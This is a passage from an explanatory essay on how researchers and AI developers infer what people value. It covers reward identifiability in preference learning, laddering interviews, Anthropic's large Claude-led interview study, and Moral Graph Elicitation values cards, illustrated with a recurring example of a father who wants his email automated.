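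Another alternative credits him with 1.5 for automating his email and nothing afterwards. As long as he spends every free hour with his children, the total is again 1.5. But once work takes up the hour, his true total is zero, while the alternative still gives 1.5. This alternative assigns the father the engineer's reward, and nothing he did before the change could have ruled it out.

This second alternative is not a potential-based change. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, other changes (apart from simple rescaling) can alter the best policy. But the course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof relies on an assumption about the possible transitions between states. Cao and colleagues explain that in any fixed world, potentials do not cover all the reward functions that fit the choices. The misleading account of the father fits because a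 free hour never led to work in the old world.

### What unlimited data would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward, even in unlimited amounts. Their most encouraging result is that people's choices between fragments of behaviour determine the reward for every step that can happen, provided that people follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly and compare every possible pair of fragments many times. If people compare only complete courses of events, their choices cannot rule out potential-based changes to the reward.

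So comparisons could in principle reveal the father's motive, but he would have to compare fragments such as automating his email, with nothing after it, and an hour with his children, with no automation before it. He would also have to judge each fragment only by the reward it contains and ignore what he expects to follow, and people don't seem to judge that way.

The result depends on people making mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, how often someone picks the option she likes less shows how far apart the two options are for her. If she never errs, her choices reveal only the order of her preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the distances matter. A safe option pays nothing, and a gamble pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability. Whether the prize is 9 or 11, someone who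 never errs ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. But the gamble is worth −0.5 on average with a prize of 9 and +0.5 with a prize of 11, so she should refuse it in the first case and take it in the second.

Skalse and colleagues emphasize that ambiguity is often harmless, because a developer can use any reward function that fits the data if they all recommend the same behaviour. This holds only while the world stays the same. They also proved that, for many kinds of data, if rewards may depend on where a step leads, a reward function learned in one world can take almost any value in the parts of a second world that work differently. An employer who fills a free hour with work has changed the world in this way.

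### Watching people in more than one world

Cao and colleagues calculated how much a person's reward function can vary and still fit her behaviour in a single environment. They assumed that she chooses with a known amount of randomness and that her reward depends on the state and the action. A researcher can then choose any expected future reward for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those numbers and her behaviour. With ten states and four actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. Her behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four actions in each state must add up to one, so ten numbers remain free.

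Observing the person's choices in a second world can remove this ambiguity. If the same reward function governs her choices in both worlds, and her actions have sufficiently different effects in each, her choices determine the reward function except for a constant added everywhere. Observing her choices under two different rates of discounting the future can also be enough. If no reward function fits both sets of choices, at least one of the researcher's assumptions is wrong.

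The practical reason to infer the reward, and not just imitate the person, comes from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a model fitted to past decisions can fail after a policy change. A program that imitated the father would fail in the same way.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a learner that can choose the worlds itself. The paper divides a person's reward into a part that belongs to the task, which the learner knows, and a part that she brings to every task, which the learner can't work out from one task alone. In its example, a car earns a task reward for parking successfully, but a considerate driver also avoids boxing in the neighbours.

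Their method uses a series of choices to estimate how much a person values each state. In each task, she can either stay in the state for good or move to a reference state worth zero. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and observes her choice. If she stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the state must be worth at least 0.5 to her. Each new task halves the remaining range, so after ten tasks, an initial range of −1 to 1 is only about 0.002 wide.

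This arrangement also removes instrumental reasons for wanting a state, because each state leads only to itself or to the reference state. For the father, it would be like offering an automated inbox that didn't give him a free hour, then asking the smallest payment he would accept to give it up. He would accept almost nothing, while the engineer would ask for more.

Researchers can rarely arrange people's lives like this. When someone else chooses the tasks, Amin and colleagues can't guarantee that the learner will identify the reward, but they can limit how many serious mistakes it makes. If the employer never fills the free hour, the father's motive may never become clear, and his assistant may never need to know it.

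The results from several worlds also assume that the reward for an action does not depend on where the action leads. If the reward can depend on that, choices in several worlds can no longer rule out potential-based changes to it, because Ng and colleagues' theorem holds whatever the actions lead to. Those changes are the harmless kind, and choices in a second world would still rule out the account that gives the father the engineer's motive.

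### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The results so far assume that people are good at getting what they want, or that they make mistakes in a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the person's rewards into behaviour and includes all their biases. A researcher sees only the behaviour. They showed that any reward function can explain it given a suitable planner, because the planner could be one that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

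The father may love his children and plan sensibly, or he may dislike their company and plan so perversely that he always does what he wants least. He would behave the same way in either case in every possible situation, so even his response to the employer's change could not show which is true.

The perverse explanation is about as simple as the loving one, so simplicity can't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the loving father into the perverse one adds only two minus signs to the program, one on the reward and one on the planner. Other absurd explanations, such as that the father wants nothing and simply behaves as he does, may be even shorter than the true one.

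A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to describe his biases in detail. For instance, people offer more for a product after seeing a high but irrelevant number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and they support this with argument but do not prove it. Their formal results also require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. But in any language that handles minus signs easily, preferring simplicity does not help rule out the reversed father.

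People still judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as sensible behaviour, which people could not have learned from observation alone. A researcher who assumes that the father generally does what he wants can learn a great deal from watching him.

Interpreting loyalty also requires an assumption of this kind. One researcher might put the party supporter's extra 2 in his reward, as something he cares about, while another might put it in his planner, as a bias that makes him choose against his own view. Both would predict that he chooses refusal 82%, 38% and 8% of the time. Varying the cue therefore measures how strongly his party influences him, but a developer still has to decide whether to respect that influence. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar objection to economists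 who try to clean up preferences by excluding choices made under addiction or without full information, arguing that the preferences can't determine which conditions to exclude.

### When a learner mistakes usefulness for reward

The usual method of learning from comparisons assumes that people judge two clips of behaviour by adding up the reward within each clip and ignoring what would happen next. Knox and colleagues doubted this in 2022. In one of their examples, a clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Adding up the rewards favours the first clip, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

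They proposed that people judge each action by its advantage, which compares it with the best action available:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Q\*(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and does as well as possible afterwards. V\*(s) is the total she can expect if she also takes the best action in s. The best action therefore has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The Bradley-Terry rule stays the same, except that it uses the sum of the advantages in each clip instead of the sum of the rewards.

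To test the idea, Knox and colleagues paid online workers to compare clips of a delivery vehicle moving on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, running into a sheep lost 50, and most other steps lost one or two. The advantage model predicted the workers' preferences better than the usual model did. But it assumes that people can recognize a good move, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

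If people judge in this way, their comparisons already reflect how useful each option is. In the father's old world, answering email by hand has an advantage of −1.5, entirely because it takes up the hour he would spend with his children. A developer who treats that figure as a reward concludes that he dislikes answering email.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines how this mistake affects a system's behaviour. If the system has learned the advantages perfectly, the mistake does no harm in the same world. The best action in each state scores zero and all the others score less, so the system gets the highest total by taking the best action every time. This is a case of Ng and colleagues' theorem, with V\* as the potential.

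Errors in the learned scores can cause harm. If a series of steps leads back to where it began with a total score slightly above zero, a system that treats the scores as rewards can repeat the loop forever and never finish the task. If every such loop has a negative total, the system will try to finish even when it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 90 small grid worlds, using simulated judges who followed the advantage model. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips, and whether the judges made random errors, giving 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared a system that took the highest-scoring action with one that treated the scores as rewards and tried to maximize their total. The two performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better. Adding clips that continued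 past the end of the task, where nothing more could be gained, brought the best actions' scores closer to zero, their correct value.

So the mistake usually did little harm, but each system acted in the same world it had learned in. The definition of advantage suggests that the mistake would matter more if that world changed. After the employer fills the father's free hour, answering email by hand is no worse for him than automating it, but the stored score is still −1.5, so a system that relied on it would keep automating.

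Knox and colleagues apply the same interpretation to chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot as if each reply stood alone, even though it is part of a conversation. This makes sense if a reply's score is an advantage, because the rater has already considered where the reply will lead, but it is hard to justify if the score measures only the immediate reward. For example, a rater may prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question only because she expects a better answer afterwards, so the score would not show whether she likes being asked questions.

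### What would separate the parts

Varying the party cue isolates loyalty only if the cue changes nothing else. People in the no-cue group who already know their party's position still respond to it, which makes loyalty look weaker than it is. If people trust their party's judgement, a cue can also change what they expect a policy to do, and a change in m would then be measured as part of g. In Cohen's job-training study, the cue also changed which values students applied to the programme, so the three parts may not add up.

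Changing the circumstances of a choice can show whether someone wants a thing for its usefulness or for its own sake, but real changes rarely affect only one consequence. Extra work might leave the engineer too tired to enjoy her automated inbox, which would weaken her preference even though she had wanted the inbox for its own sake. A researcher can describe an imaginary change instead, but people may not know how they would respond to it. The researcher also has to guess which consequence to remove. Edelman and colleagues point out that the possible comparisons are endless, so a researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already know to ask about conflicts such as those between honesty and kindness.

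Asking people for their reasons is much quicker than inferring them from choices. The father can explain in one sentence that he wants the hour with his children, which no number of choices in his old world would reveal. But people may not know their reasons, or may prefer to give more respectable ones. The students Cohen studied greatly underestimated how much their party had influenced them.

A researcher can check these methods against one another. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, as long as each rules out something the other does not. The researcher learns from the father's explanation which consequence to change. If he still wants his email automated when that would no longer free up the hour, she has reason to doubt the explanation.

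## Does asking "why do you want that?" lead from means to ends?

When asked what they want, people often name a tool or a task, as the father does when he asks for automated email. Laddering is an interview method for finding out what the tool or task is for. The interviewer keeps asking why each answer matters until the person names an end they want for its own sake.

### How laddering works

*Laddering*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, traces the method to a 1965 dissertation by the psychologist Dennis Hinkle. He studied the distinctions people use to make sense of the world and thought the more abstract ones were more likely to resist change. He devised the laddering interview to find a person's most abstract distinctions.

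Market researchers adopted laddering to learn why people buy things. In 1982, Jonathan Gutman proposed means-end theory, which links a product's attributes to their consequences for the buyer, and those consequences to the buyer's personal values. Reynolds and Gutman (1988) turned the theory into instructions for interviewers in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*.

The interviewer starts by asking the person to compare products, such as how two of three wine coolers are alike and different from the third. She asks which side of that difference the person prefers and why it is important, then asks why each answer is important. In a study of salty snacks, one woman distinguished flavored chips by their strong taste. The strong taste meant she ate less, which kept her from getting fat and gave her a better figure, and that mattered for her self-esteem.

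People often get stuck, so Reynolds and Gutman give interviewers ways to help. An interviewer can ask about the last time the person used the product, what they would do without it, or why their friends might choose it. She can also stay silent. An interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three quarters of people produce two or three ladders, and the rest can produce only one.

The answers these techniques produce may not be the person's real reasons. In one published example, a person always buys 12-ounce bottles "out of habit". Asked why they don't buy the 16-ounce size, they reply that the drink would get warm before they finished it, that throwing it away wastes money, and that they are in charge of the family budget. The researchers record the value as responsibility to family. That value may explain the habit, or the person may have thought of a respectable reason on the spot.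 In another example, the ladder ends in other people's self-esteem. A person asked why friends serve wine coolers at parties guesses that the friends want to impress people and that this is "probably related to their self-esteem".

Researchers then group similar answers, count how often one leads to another, and draw the most common links as a map. Because the map joins links from different people, it can show a complete chain from product to value that no single person gave.

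Researchers also disagree about whether people's reasons form the neat hierarchy that the method assumes. In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) reviewed studies with conflicting conclusions. Some of the studies used open conversation ("soft" laddering), and others used more rigid formats such as questionnaires ("hard" laddering). Phillips and Reynolds examined whether the conclusions conflicted because some studies had broken the method's rules.

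### Two ladders from one request

Suppose an interviewer asks the father why he wants his email automated. He answers that email takes an hour a day. She asks what he would do with the hour, and he says he would leave work at five so he could be home before his children go to bed, when they tell him about their day. He wants to be someone they talk to. When she asks why, he has no further reason to give, because he cares about it for its own sake.

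Suppose she had responded to his first answer by asking what email stops him from doing at work. He is an architect, and messages interrupt him all morning. Without them he could think about a building for three hours at a stretch and notice problems he now misses. He wants to notice them because he wants to design buildings that are good to live in, and he has no further reason for wanting that either.

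Both ladders may be accurate, but they would lead to different assistants. An assistant built on the first ladder would clear his inbox by late afternoon so he could leave on time, while one built on the second would hold his messages until noon. If an assistant couldn't do both, the ladders wouldn't show which he cared about more, so the interviewer would have to ask him.

The interviewer might never hear about the second end unless she looked for it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) report in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* that unprompted people often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later accept as important, even in decisions that matter a lot to them. Reaching an end through a single series of "why" questions is therefore weak evidence that it is the person's only end, or even the main one.

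### Means objectives and fundamental objectives

Decision analysts, who help people and organizations make difficult choices, use a similar method. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues that people should work out their values before they compare options, because options matter only as means to achieving them. In his example, people who design air pollution standards usually focus on the concentration of each pollutant. If they asked the people affected what matters to them, the designers would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

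Keeney's approach separates means objectives from fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves for the decision at hand. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions that the decision analysts Clemen and Reilly use to sort them. "Why is that important?" leads from a means towards an end, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads back. The other two, "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" and "What do you mean by that?", connect a general objective with its parts.

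The question about aspects is useful when a means is also part of the end. The father reads his children a story at bedtime. If an interviewer asks why the story is important, he may say he wants to be close to them. She may then record the story as a means to closeness, and an assistant that relied on her notes might offer to read it for him. But reading to them is part of the closeness he wants, so another way of getting them to sleep can't replace it. If she had asked what he meant by being close to them, he might have mentioned the story.

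Separating means from ends also prevents double counting. An article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, gives the example of a pipeline, where avoiding accidents matters because accidents can kill people and damage the environment. An analyst who credits a plan for preventing accidents, and again for preventing the deaths they would have caused, counts the same benefit twice.

An assistant could make the same mistake with the father. Suppose it can either automate his email, which frees half an hour, or move a late meeting, which frees an hour. If each half hour with his children is worth one point, moving the meeting wins by two points to one. But if the assistant also gives automation 1.5 points because he asked for it, automation wins by 2.5 points to two, and he gets half an hour less with his children.

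### What 80,508 Claude users wanted

In December 2025, Anthropic tried a short version of this kind of questioning. It invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude, which had already conducted 1,250 pilot interviews with professionals. Over one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

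The interviewer asked a set list of questions and chose its own follow-ups. One of the set questions was what AI would do for the person if they could "wave a magic wand". The interviewer then asked what achieving that vision would make possible. Afterwards, Claude assigned each person's vision to one main category.

| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
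| Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

Anthropic reports that many people began by talking about productivity, but turned to life outside work when the interviewer asked what being more productive would enable. Like the father in our example, some who wanted to automate their email wanted more time with their families. An office worker in Colombia valued efficiency at work because it had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic concluded that most people ultimately want AI to help them "live better, not simply work faster".

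The categories only partly support that conclusion. Life management, time freedom and financial independence, which Anthropic groups together as making room for life, add up to about 34%. Professional excellence and entrepreneurship add up to about 28%, and professional excellence was still the largest single category after the follow-up questions, so many people apparently wanted better work.

These shares also don't show how many people changed their answers. Anthropic's main report says "many" did but gives no number. To get one, researchers would have to categorize each person's first answer and compare it with their answer after the follow-up. The report also doesn't say how often Claude chose the same category a human reader would have.

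Choosing one category for each person can hide other things they value. Half of the participants mentioned saving time as a benefit at some point in the interview, although time freedom was the main category for only 11.1%. One American healthcare worker said AI had taken over so much documentation that they had more patience with nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families. Anthropic uses this as an example of professional excellence, but it could also be about caring for people. A software engineer in Poland hoped AI would help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder. Anthropic placed this under societal transformation, which it describes as wanting broad human flourishing "rather than personal gain".

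Some categories are also closer to means than others. Few people want financial independence purely for its own sake. Anthropic noticed that people in East Asia often connected it with family obligations, and one Korean participant wanted money to pay for their parents' retirement. Someone else with the same concern might have talked about having time to look after their parents, and Claude could have classified their answer as "time freedom". The percentages therefore depend partly on how far each interview went before it moved to another topic.

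### Did the follow-up question suggest the answer?

Interviews that several participants have posted online show how the follow-up worked. In three of them, the interviewer asked about the "larger hope" behind the person's wish, which assumes there is one. The engineer in the earlier example, who simply enjoys seeing machines do suitable work, would have to reject that premise to answer honestly. In a fourth, the interviewer asked what automation would "free you up to actually do", which suggests that the answer should be some other activity.

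Even so, the follow-up didn't lead these four people to family or leisure. The participant in *what the ai* wanted help with 3D modeling so they could work on independent games more often. The participant in *anthropic research subject #80,508* wanted AI to handle research and planning, compared the role they wanted to an orchestra conductor's, and then talked about taking care over quality. Three months later, this participant reread the interview and was surprised at how little their thinking had changed, which is a small sign that the interview had recorded something lasting.

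@austegard.com, who posted *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, wanted a "co-brain" that would remember all their ideas, and also help with chores such as laundry. The interviewer followed up on the co-brain, and they talked about connecting ideas that would otherwise be lost. The interviewer didn't ask what doing less laundry would make possible. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), the person was asked about a larger hope and described a more organized life. The interviewer then suggested a deeper goal, having more mental energy for work that mattered, and the person agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence of that goal than if they had named it themselves.

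People who publish their interviews are unlikely to be typical, so these four interviews can't show that Anthropic was wrong about the other 80,504. They do suggest that the follow-up left room for different answers. They also show that the ladders were short, with only one or two questions about why the person wanted what they had wished for, because the whole interview was meant to take 10 to 15 minutes and also had to cover people's experiences and fears.

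The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* argues that a pattern deserves more confidence when it appears in tens of thousands of conversations. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove the bias from a leading question. The article also points out that the participants were active Claude users, that the interview asked about hopes before fears, and that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study. People who already choose to use a chatbot may find it easier than others to imagine how AI could improve their lives.

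The interviews also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the follow-up questions contributed. In a comment on *What do you want from AI?*, an essay about the study, a reader who had run large surveys inside software products said that simple open questions had also drawn intensely personal answers. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning users to the magic-wand question alone, the AI interviewer, or a trained human interviewer. It could also vary the follow-up, asking some people about their larger hope and others what they liked about the task itself. If those asked about the task talked much less about their families, the wording would explain part of the original finding.

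A person's stated end can be useful even when the evidence for it is imperfect, because it shows what to check. In *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic looked at who gained from higher productivity. About a quarter of the interviews gave some indication of this. Most of those people named themselves, but 10% said that employers or clients were asking for more work and getting it. One French freelancer in the main study said that the ratio of work to rest "hasn't changed at all". If such people want AI to free up their evenings, a faster assistant has not given them what they want, however much they use it.

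### When has a ladder reached a value?

People can run out of reasons too early or too late, so this is an unreliable sign that the interviewer should stop. In one of Reynolds and Gutman's examples, a person likes a satisfying drink after work and explains, "I just enjoy it." The interviewer treats this answer as an obstacle and asks what they would drink instead. It turns out that beer makes them fall asleep before they can talk to their wife, and the ladder ends in good family life.

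Enjoying a drink is already something a person can want for its own sake. But it is like choosing vanilla ice cream in Taylor's example, because the person wouldn't think less of themselves if they didn't like the drink. The conversation with their wife is more likely to be a value, so the interviewer had a good reason to keep asking. Still, the person may have chosen the drink mainly because they liked it. If so, the interviewer learned about something more important than enjoying the drink, but not the main reason for the choice.

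People may also stop because they are tired or because the questions have become too personal. *Advanced*, the background notes for one laddering program, explains that the program stops after two levels because software can't notice when someone is becoming uncomfortable, as a human interviewer can. This limit protects people, but two levels will be enough to reach an end for some people and not for others.

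Dewey held that an end in one situation is a means in another. If he is right, asking "why?" may never lead to a final end. Being home at bedtime is the father's end when he plans his afternoon, but it is also a means to a good relationship with his children when they are older.

Dewey also thought that people judge their ends partly by what it takes to achieve them. He used Charles Lamb's comic story about people who discover roast pork when a house burns down, and then burn down more houses to get more. If the value of an end had nothing to do with the means, they would be acting sensibly. In the same way, the father might want something different if he learned that leaving at five would force a colleague to stay until eight. An interviewer who writes down his end is recording what he cares about given the drawbacks he knows of, and she may need to ask again when those change.

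Decision analysts accept much of this. According to *Value-Focused Thinking*, a summary of Keeney's book of that name, an end in one decision can be a means in another. But Keeney also holds that objectives should match the options available. If an objective is fundamental to a decision, the options should include everything the decision-maker could do to affect it. This gives an interviewer a rough rule for when to stop asking why. An email assistant can do a lot about whether the father leaves work on time but very little about whether his children grow up happy, so their happiness is too broad an end for a decision about email. The match is never perfect, since a late train can also keep him from getting home.

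Without such a rule, every ladder might end in happiness. Aristotle observed that nearly everyone agrees that happiness is the highest good but disagrees about what it is. If the interviewer asked the father one more question on each of his ladders, he might say both times that it would make him happy. She would then be unable to tell his wish to be home at bedtime from his wish to design good buildings. Happiness may also be the wrong answer, because he might want to be there for his children even on evenings when it makes him miserable.

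Reynolds and Gutman's worked example shows a milder form of the problem. The ladders of 67 hypothetical wine-cooler drinkers lead to only four values: accomplishment, family, belonging and self-esteem. That may be enough for an advertiser choosing a campaign theme, but an assistant could do more with an answer from lower on the ladder, such as wanting to be awake to talk to one's wife.

So an interviewer needs to find an end that the person cares about for itself and that is specific enough to guide a choice, but it doesn't have to be a final end. The father's answers differ a great deal in how much an email assistant could learn from them.

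| The father's answer | What an email assistant could learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Automate my email" | Handle as many messages as possible |
| "Save an hour a day" | Free any hour, including one in the morning |
| "Be home before my children go to bed" | Keep the late afternoon clear |
| "Be someone my children talk to" | Keep the late afternoon clear, and send no work alerts at bedtime |
| "Be happy" | Almost nothing |

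She can check whether he cares about an answer for itself by asking him to imagine that it no longer led to the next one. He might not want to save an hour in the morning if it would never get him home earlier. But he might still want to be home at bedtime even if he knew that his children would confide in him just as much without it, in which case being home at bedtime is an end for him as well as a means.

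How specific the end should be depends on what someone will use it for. "Be home before my children go to bed" works well for an email assistant, but it will be out of date in ten years. "Be someone my children talk to" will probably last longer, and it would also help an assistant that managed his phone or travel. A developer deciding how a chatbot should treat millions of people might need an even broader end, which would give less guidance in any one case.

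Laddering is worse at detecting loyalty. It can reveal a wish to belong when people have little reason to hide it. For example, one of Reynolds and Gutman's wine-cooler drinkers explains, "I want to be just like my coworkers." But the party supporter who wants chatbots to refuse to discuss abortion would probably not mention his party. Like Cohen's students, he might sincerely appeal to a value, such as protecting vulnerable people, and laddering might have led him to the same value from the opposite policy if his party had supported that instead.

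## How does an AI interviewer turn a slogan into a value?

Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried out in 2023, begins with an interview that differs from laddering. A chatbot asks people what they pay attention to when they make their own choices. The researchers expect someone who has only picked up a slogan to find this hard to answer.

### What the chatbot asks

Participants choose one of three contentious messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Participants then type what they think ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

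Participants don't have to write or rank replies. *OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report from the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, argues that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond but can agree much more about what it should consider.

Most people aren't used to talking about their values in this way, so they usually begin with a goal, a rule or a slogan. The chatbot, which runs on GPT-4, has four ways to follow up. The table shows them with invented questions for the party supporter.

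| Follow-up | What it asks about | A question for the party supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | What the person attends to when choosing by the value | When a friend asks you about something painful, what do you look out for before you answer? |
| Underlying good | The good thing that a rule is there to enable | What would go well if chatbots stayed out of this? |
| Personal history | A time when the person lived by the value | Have you ever decided not to give someone advice? What did you notice? |
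| Role models | Someone the person admires for living by it | Who handles these conversations well, and what do they pay attention to? |

When someone answers with a slogan or rule, the chatbot can ask what good it is meant to serve. If they get stuck, it can ask about their personal history, and if they can't think of a story, it can ask about their role models.

All four are meant to produce a list of attentional policies, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. The idea draws on research that treats a choice as a series of smaller decisions. Someone looking for an apartment might reject one street because of the noise and one building because of the stairs, so a record of what she noticed also shows her criteria. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) had already proposed treating values as attentional policies,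 to give economists and designers of recommender systems an alternative to relying only on people's choices to infer what benefits them.

Suppose the crisis-line volunteer describes how she decides what to say to a frightened girl. She checks that the line is clear, listens for pauses where the girl seems to want to say more, and tries to find out whether the girl has an adult she trusts. The chatbot should drop any criterion that is merely instrumental, such as the clear line, which matters only because the volunteer can't help a caller she can't hear. Listening for pauses may be part of what she thinks it means to treat a frightened person well. Klingefjord and colleagues call such a criterion "constitutive" because the person considers attending to it part of living well. Finding out whether the girl has a trusted adult could be either instrumental or constitutive, so the chatbot would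 have to ask.

This differs from laddering, in which an interviewer keeps asking "why?" and the answers get broader, perhaps ending at happiness. The father wants to be someone his children talk to, so the chatbot would ask what he notices at bedtime when he is being that person. His answer would be more detailed than the goal he started with, and more useful to an assistant.

### Writing and merging the cards

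Once the chatbot has enough criteria, the language model follows a second set of instructions to write a values card. The card has a title, a sentence describing the value and a short list of attentional policies. In a 2024 talk on this work, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore the title and description, which are "not super important", and look at the list. For example, someone who tries to be honest by noticing how the words feel in their body would get a different card from someone who tries to be honest by considering the strength of the evidence.

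Many participants will describe nearly the same value, so the system tries to merge duplicates. It does this before the participant sees a card. First, it converts the new list of policies into numbers that represent its meaning and looks for existing cards with similar numbers. Then it asks a language model whether any of them expresses the same value. Two cards count as the same only if they pass four tests:

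- Someone told to follow one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other.
- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards are about equally detailed.
- The people who produced them would regard any remaining difference as an oversight and agree to correct both cards.

Suppose a school counselor also listens for pauses, but checks whether a student is ready for advice before giving any. If the volunteer read the counselor's card and said she should have mentioned that check too, the two cards could merge. If she thought frightened callers need advice whether or not they are ready, the cards should stay separate. In practice, a language model has to predict her response.

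If the system finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and the chatbot asks how well it represents what they care about. So people sometimes approve wording from someone else's interview. If there is no match, the system adds the new card to the collection.

### Why slogans should drop out

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people learn what a value requires them to notice only by acting on it regularly. The volunteer can describe the pauses because she has taken many calls. A speech might convince the party supporter that chatbots must stay out of abortion, but it wouldn't teach him what to listen for when a frightened girl asks for help.

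Someone who answers with a slogan may still have a value that led them to it. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks that flat organizations are right and hierarchical ones wrong. This person may value hearing out people who have little power, or may value efficiency and think large hierarchies are wasteful. Others adopt the same view because of peer pressure, or because they like sharing a cause. The chatbot therefore tries to find out what led the person to the slogan instead of discarding the answer.

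Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that this works for well-meaning participants, such as the party supporter, and accept that malicious ones would require other measures. A campaigner, for example, could invent a personal story or have another chatbot write one.

The argument also has gaps when everyone is well-meaning. The question about role models lets people describe a value they have admired but never acted on. The party supporter could name a politician and repeat what he has heard that politician say. The interview can also miss a value that someone lives by but can't describe. A nurse who is good at calming patients may not know what she notices. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which set out the plan in 2023, listed the risk of favoring more introspective people.

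A more serious problem arises when a slogan has no value behind it. If the interview could distinguish the values people live by from borrowed slogans, it should sometimes produce no card, yet 97% of participants in the trial got one. In a footnote to its later report, the Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and that the chatbot then "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". The person may well hold that value, but it isn't why they wanted the rule, and a developer reading the card can't tell. For example, the party supporter might end up with a sincere card about listening patiently to friends, which has nothing to do with why he wants chatbots to refuse.

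The Meaning Alignment Institute also designed the interview to make motives more relatable. Its 2023 plan describes interviewing someone with a "bad value" such as white supremacy until they agree that their underlying value is something like "protecting my community". That may be what the person cares about, or it may be the most presentable description they would accept. It also leaves out whom they include in the community and whom they want to protect it from. The Institute says that having the language model write the cards makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. Some of the agreement between opposing sides could therefore come from how the cards are written.

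### An interview about abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview, choosing the participant whose first answer about abortion a language model had rated the most ideological. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that "you would be committing murder."

The chatbot asked for a personal story about a decision based on these values, and she replied with the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about" herself. Since then she had matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. The chatbot asked what she attends to when she reflects like this, and she said she thinks of how others would feel. She also remembered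 how scared and worried she had been, and that she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions.

At this point the method seemed to be working. The chatbot had moved the conversation from an accusation to criteria that could help ChatGPT answer the girl. A reply based on these criteria might acknowledge her fear, then help her think about the people affected and the consequences of each choice.

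But the chatbot then asked whether these elements opened up new possibilities and helped her towards the right path. She said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible for guidance. It asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both. Next it showed her a card called "Religious Adherence". The card's instruction to ChatGPT was to help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and its list included much less of the interview than one might expect.

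| What she said | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| Abortion is murder, and the baby feels pain and has a soul | Nothing |
| The Bible guides Christians in almost any circumstance | Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide decisions, and actions that align with those beliefs |
| She thinks of how others would feel | Nothing |
| She was scared and worried | Nothing |
| She hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions | Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs |
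| Nothing about loyalty or blessing | Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles |

The card removes the slogan and keeps her view that faith should guide a decision like this one, but it leaves out her reason for opposing abortion. The chatbot never asked what good the commandment protects, although one of its four follow-ups is designed for this kind of answer. She might have talked about protecting a child who can't protect itself. Whether that conviction is a value is open to argument, but someone who saw only the card couldn't consider the question.

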